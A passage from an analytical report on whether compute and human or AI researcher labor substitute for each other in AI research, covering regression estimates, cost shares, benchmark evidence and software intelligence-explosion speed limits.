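| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
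| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

One version of the estimate excludes 2024 because AI may already have been helping with research by then, and the method counts only human labor. Excluding that year barely changed the results.

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but this overstates how well the other results support the baseline. From 2020 onward, the range around the estimate of 1.49 easily includes 1, and with the adjusted price of compute the estimate falls below 1.

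A reader of the early version pointed out that when algorithms become more efficient, a lab can run the same experiment on fewer chips, so the effective price of compute has fallen relative to its rental price. Whitfill and Wu agreed and adjusted the price, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. This gave an estimate of 0.89.

However, more efficient algorithms also give each researcher more effective compute. If A stands for efficiency, the rule becomes

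ln(A × K/H) = σ × ln(A × w/r) + constant

and A belongs on both sides. Adding the same upward trend to both sides pulls a slope of 2.58 toward 1, but it can't take it below 1 if the variables are steady trends. The fall to 0.89 suggests that Whitfill and Wu adjusted only the price. Under the same steady-trend assumption, adjusting both sides gives a σ of about 1.5. The adjustment makes no such difference to the near-frontier version, because efficiency cancels out of the number of experiments.

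### Cause and effect in a small sample

Whitfill and Wu's regressions are valid only if relative wages change for reasons unrelated to how much compute each researcher uses. But compute use may itself affect wages. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, for example, labs will give them more of it and pay them more. Compute per researcher and wages then rise together even if labs aren't replacing people with chips.

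To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that affects what labs pay but should have no direct effect on how they do research. The estimates hardly changed. The instrument is rather weak for the near-frontier version, with a test statistic of 9.9, just under the usual minimum of 10. A more serious problem is that local wages, relative wages and compute per researcher all rose over the period. An instrument that mostly follows a trend can't separate the effect of prices from the effect of anything else that follows the same trend.

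The 27 observations also contain less independent information than their number suggests. Each lab's figures move fairly smoothly from year to year, so a decade of data on one lab is closer to a single long trend than to ten separate experiments. The standard errors are clustered by lab, but this method is unreliable with only four labs and usually makes the errors too small.

Slow hiring is one of several other things that could have raised compute per researcher in these years. The CES function implies that a lab that gets more money from investors should expand staff and compute in proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged. But a lab can rent another 10,000 chips faster than it can find, train and manage another 500 good researchers. If it spends the new money on compute first, the ratio rises without any change in prices. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs' budgets depend largely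 on investors' expectations, more than on current revenue, so budgets can jump well before a lab has had time to hire.

Slow hiring adds a cost of labor that measured wages leave out. Suppose the true σ is 1 and measured relative wages double over some period. If the cost of finding and managing people also doubles the true price of a researcher relative to her wage, the lab will act as if relative wages had quadrupled, and compute per researcher will quadruple. A regression on measured wages will then give a σ of 2.

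Pay in shares has a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of pay, which doesn't bias their estimate of σ if the true share is constant. But if salary fell from 40% to 20% of pay as shares became more valuable, total pay grew by twice the factor their figures show, and they overestimated the baseline σ. The rental rate for compute may also differ from what Anthropic paid, because large buyers get discounts and some of its compute came through its partnership with Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in the company.

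Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that their assumption about costs may be wrong, especially for OpenAI and Anthropic since 2021, and suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the regression as a partial fix. They also acknowledged that σ may change over time. The published paper lists further caveats: it isn't clear which version is right, the data are unreliable, the growth of training runs accounts for much of the variation, and the model treats all researchers as equally skilled.

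### Cost shares

Cost shares, the percentages of the research budget that go to staff and to compute, are a simpler way to use the same assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues prove that when a lab minimizes its costs, each input's cost share equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. This elasticity is the percentage by which effort rises when the lab adds 1% more of the input.

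At the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's price is proportional to the effort that one more unit adds. Multiplying both by the input's quantity shows that spending on it is proportional to its contribution to effort. Because doubling every input doubles effort, these contributions add up to total effort, so each input's share of spending equals the share of effort it contributes.

OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Compute's share was therefore 59%, so 1% more compute would raise research effort by 0.59%, and 1% more staff would raise it by 0.41%. Analysts who included stock pay and a broader set of research costs, and left out staff who don't do research, got a compute share of about 75%. The two thirds used earlier is the average of these two shares.

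The $1 billion is only the amount OpenAI labeled as research, spread over several years. Counting all $5 billion of its research compute against the same $700 million raises compute's share to 88%. Epoch AI has published comparable figures for three other developers, and Anthropic's filing has a more recent one.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Staff | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
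| OpenAI, 2024, "research" only | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 59% |
| OpenAI, 2024, all research compute | $5.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 88% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion or more | $3.15 billion | At least 65% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

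The 2025 staff figure for Anthropic is its total expenses minus compute, so it includes other costs. All the staff figures include people who do no research, which makes compute's share look smaller than it is. Leaving out stock pay at OpenAI has the opposite effect.

Cost shares equal elasticities only if labs choose the cheapest mix of labor and compute, and one critic of Whitfill and Wu's early version doubted that they do. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, staff matter about 2.5 times as much as compute at the margin, and a cost-minimizing lab would spend on them in that proportion. He put actual staff spending at only 0.28 times compute spending, about 9 times lower than his guesses imply. With OpenAI's ratio of 0.7, the gap is 3.5-fold. Either his guesses are far off or something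 other than today's wages and chip prices is driving the labs' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues answer that when a lab doesn't choose the cheapest mix, its cost shares still reflect what it believes each input is worth.

Estimating σ requires seeing how the cost share changes as prices change, because a share at one moment, such as 59%, is compatible with any elasticity. This evidence can be fragile, as it is in the case of Anthropic's filing. If research took two thirds of the compute bill in both periods, Anthropic spent $2.90 on research compute for each dollar of staff costs in the first half of 2025 and $1.90 a year later. Staff costs per employee rose 2.2-fold over that time. If the price of compute stayed about the same, the fall in compute's share implies a σ of about 0.45, so compute and labor would be complements.

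But most of the rise in staff costs was stock pay, which grew by $1.9 billion. Without that increase, the cost per employee fell by about 12% while compute per employee rose 1.4-fold, which is inconsistent with any positive σ. The estimate therefore depends on whether the rising value of Anthropic's shares made its researchers more expensive to the company, and two data points from one lab can't show that.

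### Data that would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 estimates "inconclusive". They would like labs to assign random amounts of staff and compute to different teams and measure how much progress each makes. Random assignment would remove the problem of cause and effect, because neither investors nor share prices would decide which team got what. The experiment would be expensive, and they suggest varying the amount of AI labor as a cheaper alternative to varying the number of people.

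The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The third answer matters most for estimating σ. The critic guesses that doubling researchers would raise progress 1.5-fold and doubling compute would raise it 1.18-fold. Given those guesses, σ would be about 0.46 if a manager said that doubling both would double progress, and exactly 1 if she said it would raise progress 1.77-fold (1.5 × 1.18). These answers differ by only 13%, and managers would be guessing about a situation they have never been in, so a survey would need many respondents to tell the two answers apart.

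## Checking the answer against other evidence on what limits research

Spending data do not show whether labs are short of people or compute, and a survey would collect only opinions. Other evidence comes from cases where one input changes a lot while the other stays roughly the same. These cases were not designed to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, but some values of σ fit them better than others.

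### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Suppose two labs have equally good staff, but one has a tenth of the other's compute. In the CES function with equal weights, the research effort of the lab with less compute is 55% of the other's if labor and compute are perfect substitutes, 32% if σ is 1, 18% if σ is 0.5 and 10% if they are perfect complements. It falls behind in every case, so falling behind does not show that compute is the binding input. The relevant evidence is how much original research it still produces.

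Some Chinese labs are in roughly this position. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. A small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of many months because the best models' scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark.

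A follower can stay close without doing much research of its own. It can copy methods that a leader has already proved, or train on the leader's output (often called distillation). Epoch AI asks whether each route helps poor labs more than rich ones, since a method that helps both equally would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

Teams can copy new advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a copy still needs a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Rich labs also copy poor ones. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on them than on final training runs.

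Distillation probably helps poorer labs more than richer ones. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold but less than tenfold. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

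Neither route can put a lab in front. To lead, a lab has to find new methods faster than its rivals, and Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute have the advantage here, because testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of it. It points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But DeepSeek developed a more efficient form of attention and a widely used method of reinforcement learning, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June. A lab with less compute may also take more risks, since it loses less when a small training run fails.

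This record is consistent with compute mattering a great deal, but the comparison doesn't hold labor fixed. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. If the richer labs also have stronger researchers, as Epoch AI thinks they probably do, we can't tell how much of their lead came from compute.

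### More thinking on the same chips

An experiment can hold compute fixed and change only the researcher. If compute strictly limited research, a better researcher would get little more out of the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran such an experiment in *TasteVal*, mostly with AI models as the researchers.

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures the last two. It has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test proposes experiments but never writes code. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code in every trial, so differences in coding skill don't affect the result. Each run gets one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same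 limits without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needs to reach it

The score is the lower of the two runs' final scores. If the expert finishes at that score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

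GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had 2.30, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Choosing and interpreting experiments better therefore had the same effect as about 85 times as much compute on these tasks. This is strong evidence against perfect complements, at least for research on this scale. The gain in results was much smaller than the gain in speed, so a multiplier of 2.30 does not mean 2.3 times as much progress. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months.

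Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much a single model, Opus 5.0, thought. They ran it at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and then in a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) during an experiment before it could sit idle, unless the experiment ended first. Its multiplier rose at every step. With the most thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment, listed the results that would make it stop early, and searched the literature more widely. The last step raised the multiplier 1.38-fold, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

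That last step increased the total cost of a run by 53%. By the benchmark's definition, a 1.38-fold multiplier is worth 38% more GPU time, which would have added only about 38% to the cost. On a single H100, extra thinking was therefore slightly more expensive than the compute it replaced. In a large experiment, it could be much cheaper. Forty hours on one H100 cost $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, but 40 hours on a thousand H100s cost $100,000. If the same thinking cost perhaps a few hundred dollars and still saved a quarter of the compute, it would save about $25,000, but whether it would save that much compute is unknown.

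There are several reasons to doubt it. TasteVal's scores are quick, clean and available throughout, which is rare in frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models also didn't think of anything fundamentally new. In a sample of 540 final submissions, a model acting as judge found none with a component missing from the existing literature, though it found none among the human submissions either. Most important for σ, each run had one chip and did one experiment at a time, so the test is weak evidence about ideas that need thousands of chips.

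### The same chips with slower researchers

Thought experiments can go to sizes that no benchmark reaches. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute in total:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
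| Quality | All at the median of today's labs | Like today's labs after fast hiring | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp is a future frontier lab. AutomatedCorp is the same lab with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has fewer staff than NormalCorp, and they work 50 times slower.

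If compute alone limited research, SlowCorp would achieve about as much as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland expect most people to find this absurd. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total output in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that human thinking speed isn't special, so if a cut in labor slows research at least tenfold, a comparable increase should speed it up at least tenfold. They think a 20-fold speedup is most likely.

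The CES function shows how much work the symmetry does. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for people getting in each other's way by counting five times the staff as about 3 times the labor, and 50 times the staff as also about 3 times. With the 50-fold difference in speed, and ignoring quality, SlowCorp has about 154 times less labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times more. If compute and labor have equal weights at NormalCorp, the results are:

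| σ | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 times less research | 47 times more |
| 1 | 12 times less | 13 times more |
| 0.5 | 78 times less | 2 times more |

The two changes are about equal only when σ is 1, so assuming they are symmetric is close to assuming the answer. Being sure that SlowCorp would be at least ten times slower rules out a σ of 2 but not a σ of 0.5, under which automation would only double the pace. A stronger intuition that SlowCorp would be extremely slow should make one less confident in a large speedup from automation.

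Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with wheat. A farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but 100 times more water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because its compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without either input becoming a hard limit. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could use the same wheat argument to conclude that human-speed researchers would add little, and they would be wrong.

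Their critics have replied to each point. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), objected that compute had grown enormously but the number of near-frontier experiments had not, so history never tested what happens when researchers vastly outnumber those experiments. The aliens would have more chips than they could use and would not ask for more. Researchers at real labs do ask for more, which suggests that they are not in the aliens' position.

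Greenblatt replied that a company with automated researchers could train smaller models, perhaps using about 10²⁵ operations per run. The company would give up roughly four years' worth of algorithmic progress, but it could run many experiments close to full scale. That would weaken the limit a lot if the company quickly made up the lost progress, but nobody has tried it.

Another reader thought SlowCorp would fail because labs have fitted their methods to today's ratio of compute to people, a reason that has little to do with σ. A company that suddenly had 625,000 H100s per researcher would not know what to do with them. If the field had always worked with so few people, it would have automated its searches over training settings long ago and built training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would then do much better, and intuitions about today's labs would overstate how much labor matters.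 Adapting would presumably also help AutomatedCorp use its scarce compute better, but it would take time.

A third limit is organization. One commenter pointed out that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and estimated the speedup at nearer 10-fold than 20-fold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that research effort is limited by the available methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. If organization is what limits a lab, adding researchers or chips would help less than expected.

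### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The dispute over near-frontier experiments is about how well a small test predicts a large one, which Whitfill and Wu's formula represents as x. If x is large, extra researchers can always find something useful to do, but if it is close to 1, researchers must wait for a share of the largest runs to test any serious idea.

Many pretraining innovations took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which a single H100 at 25% utilization would finish in under two days. A cap at the training compute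 of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, since they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

The compute behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold. If useful experiments had to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the two rates should be about equal. But Barnett counted only the published experiments in the first paper on each idea. That leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests at scale, which may use most of labs' compute.

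Researchers have also checked directly whether small models rank the options in the same order as larger ones:

- **Choice of training data.** *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 different datasets. Models with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) picked the better of two datasets for a model of 1 billion about 80% of the time. With finer-grained measures of performance, some benchmarks allowed the same accuracy from 0.01% of the compute. This corresponds to an x of 10,000, at the price of one wrong choice in five.
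- **Settings for reinforcement learning.** *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked five settings on a model of 0.5 billion parameters and on one of 7 billion. The two rankings differed by a single swap of neighbors. Some high learning rates, which change the model more at each step, looked promising on the small model but could harm the large one.
- **Post-training methods.** Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared ways of training a finished model further to solve school math problems. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, came last of the five methods that Li ran at every size when the model had 1.5 billion parameters, with 39% of answers correct. At 7 billion it came first, with 86%.

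Part of Li's reversal, which seems to count against small experiments, may come from his using the same learning rate for every method. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this practice can change which method wins. They ranked 23 training-data recipes on a small model at one standard learning rate, then compared that ranking with one from a larger model tuned separately for each recipe. The rankings disagreed badly. When they trained the small model at a very low learning rate instead, the correlation between the rankings rose above 0.95, where 1 means identical order. The fix needed no extra chips, only an understanding of why the first test failed. Better research can therefore raise x, and to that extent labor replaces compute even for experiments that seem to need scale.

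Small runs understate some gains, however well a researcher designs them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time. Most gave the same modest saving in compute at every size tested, and together they saved less than tenfold. But switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer saved about 8-fold at a low level of quality, 29-fold at a higher one, and by extrapolation about 77-fold at the compute of leading models in 2017. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was better but missed most of the saving.

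It might have missed another advance. Early scaling laws, the rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, came partly from models too small to show the right balance. The later rule, Chinchilla, performs about as well as the old one on small runs and better on large ones. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two advances account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figure is extrapolated far beyond the sizes they tested.

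Abilities that exist only in large models are even harder to study. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks models do no better than chance until their training compute is large, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) finds that general measures of how well a small model predicts text are a poor guide to its later performance on tasks. A small run may therefore give no signal about these abilities, however carefully researchers analyze the results.

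There is probably no single x for AI research. Routine improvements seem to transfer well enough for small tests to sort most of the good from the bad, but a few large advances show their value only at scale. The public tests also stop at 1 to 7 billion parameters, far below frontier size, and a lab still needs a large run to find out whether an idea works at full scale. One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post guessed that labs normally validate new algorithms within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute, but he had no inside knowledge.

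### Tests that would settle the matter

The most direct test is the one that Cunningham and colleagues favor, in which a lab assigns compute and staff to its teams at random. Varying compute alone would show how much more progress a team makes with more chips. To find σ, the lab must also vary the number of people, and see whether extra people help more in teams that have plenty of compute. The CES function with equal weights gives quite different predictions:

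| σ | Gain from doubling staff, a quarter of normal compute | Gain from doubling staff, four times normal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 67% |

These differences are much larger than the 13% gap that a survey of managers would have to detect, because the lab pushes the ratio of compute to people far from its usual value. The trial would still be hard to run well. Teams share ideas, so a discovery in one would raise output in the others. The lab would need a common measure of progress, such as how much compute an idea saves at a fixed quality. A trial of a few months would also end before teams had adapted to their new budgets, which is the same objection raised to SlowCorp. The lab also can't randomize its largest training runs, because it has only a few.

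A benchmark like TasteVal could run a smaller version. Jaffe and Sherburn varied the amount of thinking with GPU time fixed at 40 hours. Running every level of thinking at 10, 40 and 160 hours would show whether thinking becomes more or less valuable as compute grows. At $282 for an average run with the best model, even several hundred runs would cost less than a lab spends on one researcher in a year. The results would apply only to small experiments, so a lab would have to repeat them with hundreds or thousands of chips per run to learn anything about the frontier.

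The easiest evidence on x to get may already be in the labs' records. A lab that has tested hundreds of ideas at several scales could calculate how often small-scale results predicted large-scale ones, and whether the failures were mostly minor tweaks or major changes. Barnett similarly suggests that outsiders ask researchers how much compute went into failed and unpublished experiments for each idea that worked. US export controls could also provide evidence, because they cut the compute available to Chinese labs for reasons unrelated to those labs' research. Comparing how many new methods each lab produced before and after the controls tightened would come closer to a randomized trial than comparing rich labs with poor ones. This would require yearly figures for those labs' research compute and research staff, and so far only MiniMax and Z.ai have published even the compute figures.

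## Recalculating the ratio when AI systems do research

Every ratio so far has divided compute by a number of people, which becomes a worse measure of research labor as AI systems take over more of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D work done by AI systems largely on their own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If the denominator includes AI systems, compute per unit of research labor can fall sharply while compute per human keeps rising.

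### Counting the AI researchers

Whitfill and Wu add the two kinds of labor together:

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A is the quality of the lab's algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

The formula assumes an AI system that can replace a human researcher at every task, which today's systems can't do. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The calculations below therefore describe a lab that already has a system capable of fully replacing a researcher.

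Chan and colleagues also give the numbers needed to estimate c. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so 500,000 tokens count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily tokens by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten either way. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for work other than research at the end of 2025. If those chips produce the 10¹³ tokens, each H100-equivalent does the work of about 20 researchers.

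Dean (2025) reached a similar figure with a different calculation in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast has 400,000 H100-equivalents running 300,000 copies of a very large model in early 2027, each thinking about 20 times as fast as a person. That is 15 human-speed thinkers per H100-equivalent working around the clock, or about 45 researchers working eight-hour days. Both estimates treat a token of AI output as worth about as much as a human thought, which nobody has established.

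Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and 1.2 million H100-equivalents of research compute, about the ratio estimated earlier for Anthropic's research staff at the end of 2025. Each H100-equivalent can run 20 AI researchers. To keep the example simple, the lab does no final training runs, so every chip runs either AI researchers or experiments.

| Chips running AI researchers | Research labor | Chips left for experiments | Research compute per human | Experiment compute per unit of research labor |
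|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 450 | 10,000 | 1,199,550 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 4,950 | 100,000 | 1,195,050 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 72,000 (6%) | 1.44 million | 1,128,000 | 1,200 | 0.78 |
| 600,000 (50%) | 12 million | 600,000 | 1,200 | 0.05 |

The lab gets ten times the labor by moving less than 0.05% of its chips from experiments to running AI researchers, and a hundred times the labor by moving 0.4%. At the low end of the estimate, with 2 AI researchers per H100-equivalent, the hundredfold increase would take 4%. The copies use a small share of the lab's chips, at least until the lab wants millions of them.

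Suppose that a year later the lab has four times as many chips and twice as many people, its algorithms are three times as efficient, and it still uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers. Research compute per human doubles to 2,400 H100-equivalents. But the AI workforce grows twelvefold, to 17 million, so experiment compute per unit of research labor falls from 0.78 to 0.26.

Buying more chips didn't cause that fall. Once AI labor dwarfs human labor, and if s is the share of research chips that run AI researchers,

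experiment compute per unit of research labor ≈ (1 − s) ÷ s × c ÷ A

The ratio doesn't depend on how many chips the lab has. A lab with ten times the chips has ten times the experiment compute and ten times the AI researchers. The ratio changes only when the lab divides its chips differently between experiments and AI researchers, or when each AI researcher needs less compute to run.

Real labs are probably a long way from such ratios, but the share s is rising quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not say what the share was after that growth.

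### The speed limit

How much AI labor speeds up research depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ, or equivalently ρ) in the CES function, so dividing compute by combined human and AI labor doesn't measure the speedup. Forethought uses this function with equal weights on compute and labor, holds compute at 1, and interprets the result as the pace of software progress.

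If ρ = −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), ten times the labor gives a labor term of 10^−0.2 = 0.63. The compute term stays at 1, so the average of the two is 0.815. Raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives 2.8, so research goes 2.8 times as fast. As labor grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the average falls to 0.5. Since 0.5^−5 = 32, no number of AI researchers could make research more than 32 times as fast as today without more compute.

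| Research labor | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| ×100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| ×1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 |
| ×1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

The columns differ little at ten times the labor but by a factor of almost four at a thousand times, and the ceilings differ by a factor of 180.

The equal weights, chosen only for convenience, matter as much as ρ does. If labs choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the weight on compute should equal compute's share of the research budget today, which was estimated at 59% to 88% for OpenAI and Anthropic. With a weight of two thirds and ρ still at −0.2, ten times the labor gives only 1.9 times the pace, a hundred times the labor gives 3.1 times, and the ceiling with unlimited labor falls from 32 times to 7.6. With a weight of 88%, the ceiling is 1.9.

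Extra research effort speeds up progress even less if researchers duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising research effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.7, a sixfold increase in effort would make progress 3.5 times as fast.

### Epoch AI's objection and Forethought's replies

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for a tight limit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. The article argues that researcher effort is probably not the only input, because progress also needs the data that experiments produce. Of the software fields Epoch AI looked at, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each growing about three to four times a year. That suggests experiments matter,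 although it can't show whether researchers could have made up for having fewer of them.

For the strength of the complementarity, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, a σ of 0.7 between capital and labor. Epoch AI concluded that if AI research were similar, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that no good estimate existed for AI research, and that the evidence was poor enough that σ could be 1 or more.

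Tom Davidson, replying for Forethought, couldn't tell exactly how Epoch AI had reached its factor of ten, so he reconstructed the argument with ρ = −0.4, which gives a maximum speed of about six times today's. Besides his objections to using manufacturing estimates at all, covered earlier, he argues that the true ρ should be closer to zero.

One reason is that production methods adapt. Economists who look at longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, and for long-run growth a σ of 1 fits well. Davidson cites economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms struggle to use a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent methods suited to the new mix of inputs. In a factory this might take decades. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since finding out which new methods work would take experiments,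 which run only as fast as the chips allow.

Davidson also argues that improving researchers should run into the limit less than adding researchers would. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. In the table above, with ρ = −0.2, a sixfold gain takes a hundred times the labor. So if the guess is right, either the best researcher is worth about a hundred median ones or the limit is looser than ρ = −0.2 implies. But the guess comes from only eight people and concerns a hypothetical lab.

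A CES function with σ below 1 describes a process that stops when any one input runs short. Davidson's more important argument is that AI progress has several possible routes, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones, and building better software around existing models. He argues that a lab needs only one route that isn't short of compute. The strength of this argument depends on how far the routes that need little compute go before they run out, and the evidence on small experiments suggested that they miss some of the largest advances. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson also considers it a key question whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

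Finally, Davidson thinks that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a lab today, a maximum speed below 10 times the current pace would be implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to ρ = −0.3 and a ceiling of 30 to about −0.2, which is where his range of −0.2 to 0 comes from. With a two-thirds weight on compute, ρ would have to be above −0.18 for a ceiling over 10 and above −0.12 for one over 30. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic can accept a low ceiling.

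The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Davidson expects compute to become the limit after labor has grown by several orders of magnitude, and puts the chance of an explosion despite that limit at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, in under a year with no new hardware. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software-only explosion mostly because of limits on experiment compute and real-world data.

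### When progress would keep accelerating

A speed limit caps how fast research can go at any moment. Whether progress keeps accelerating is a separate question, because each improvement in algorithms adds AI researchers, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

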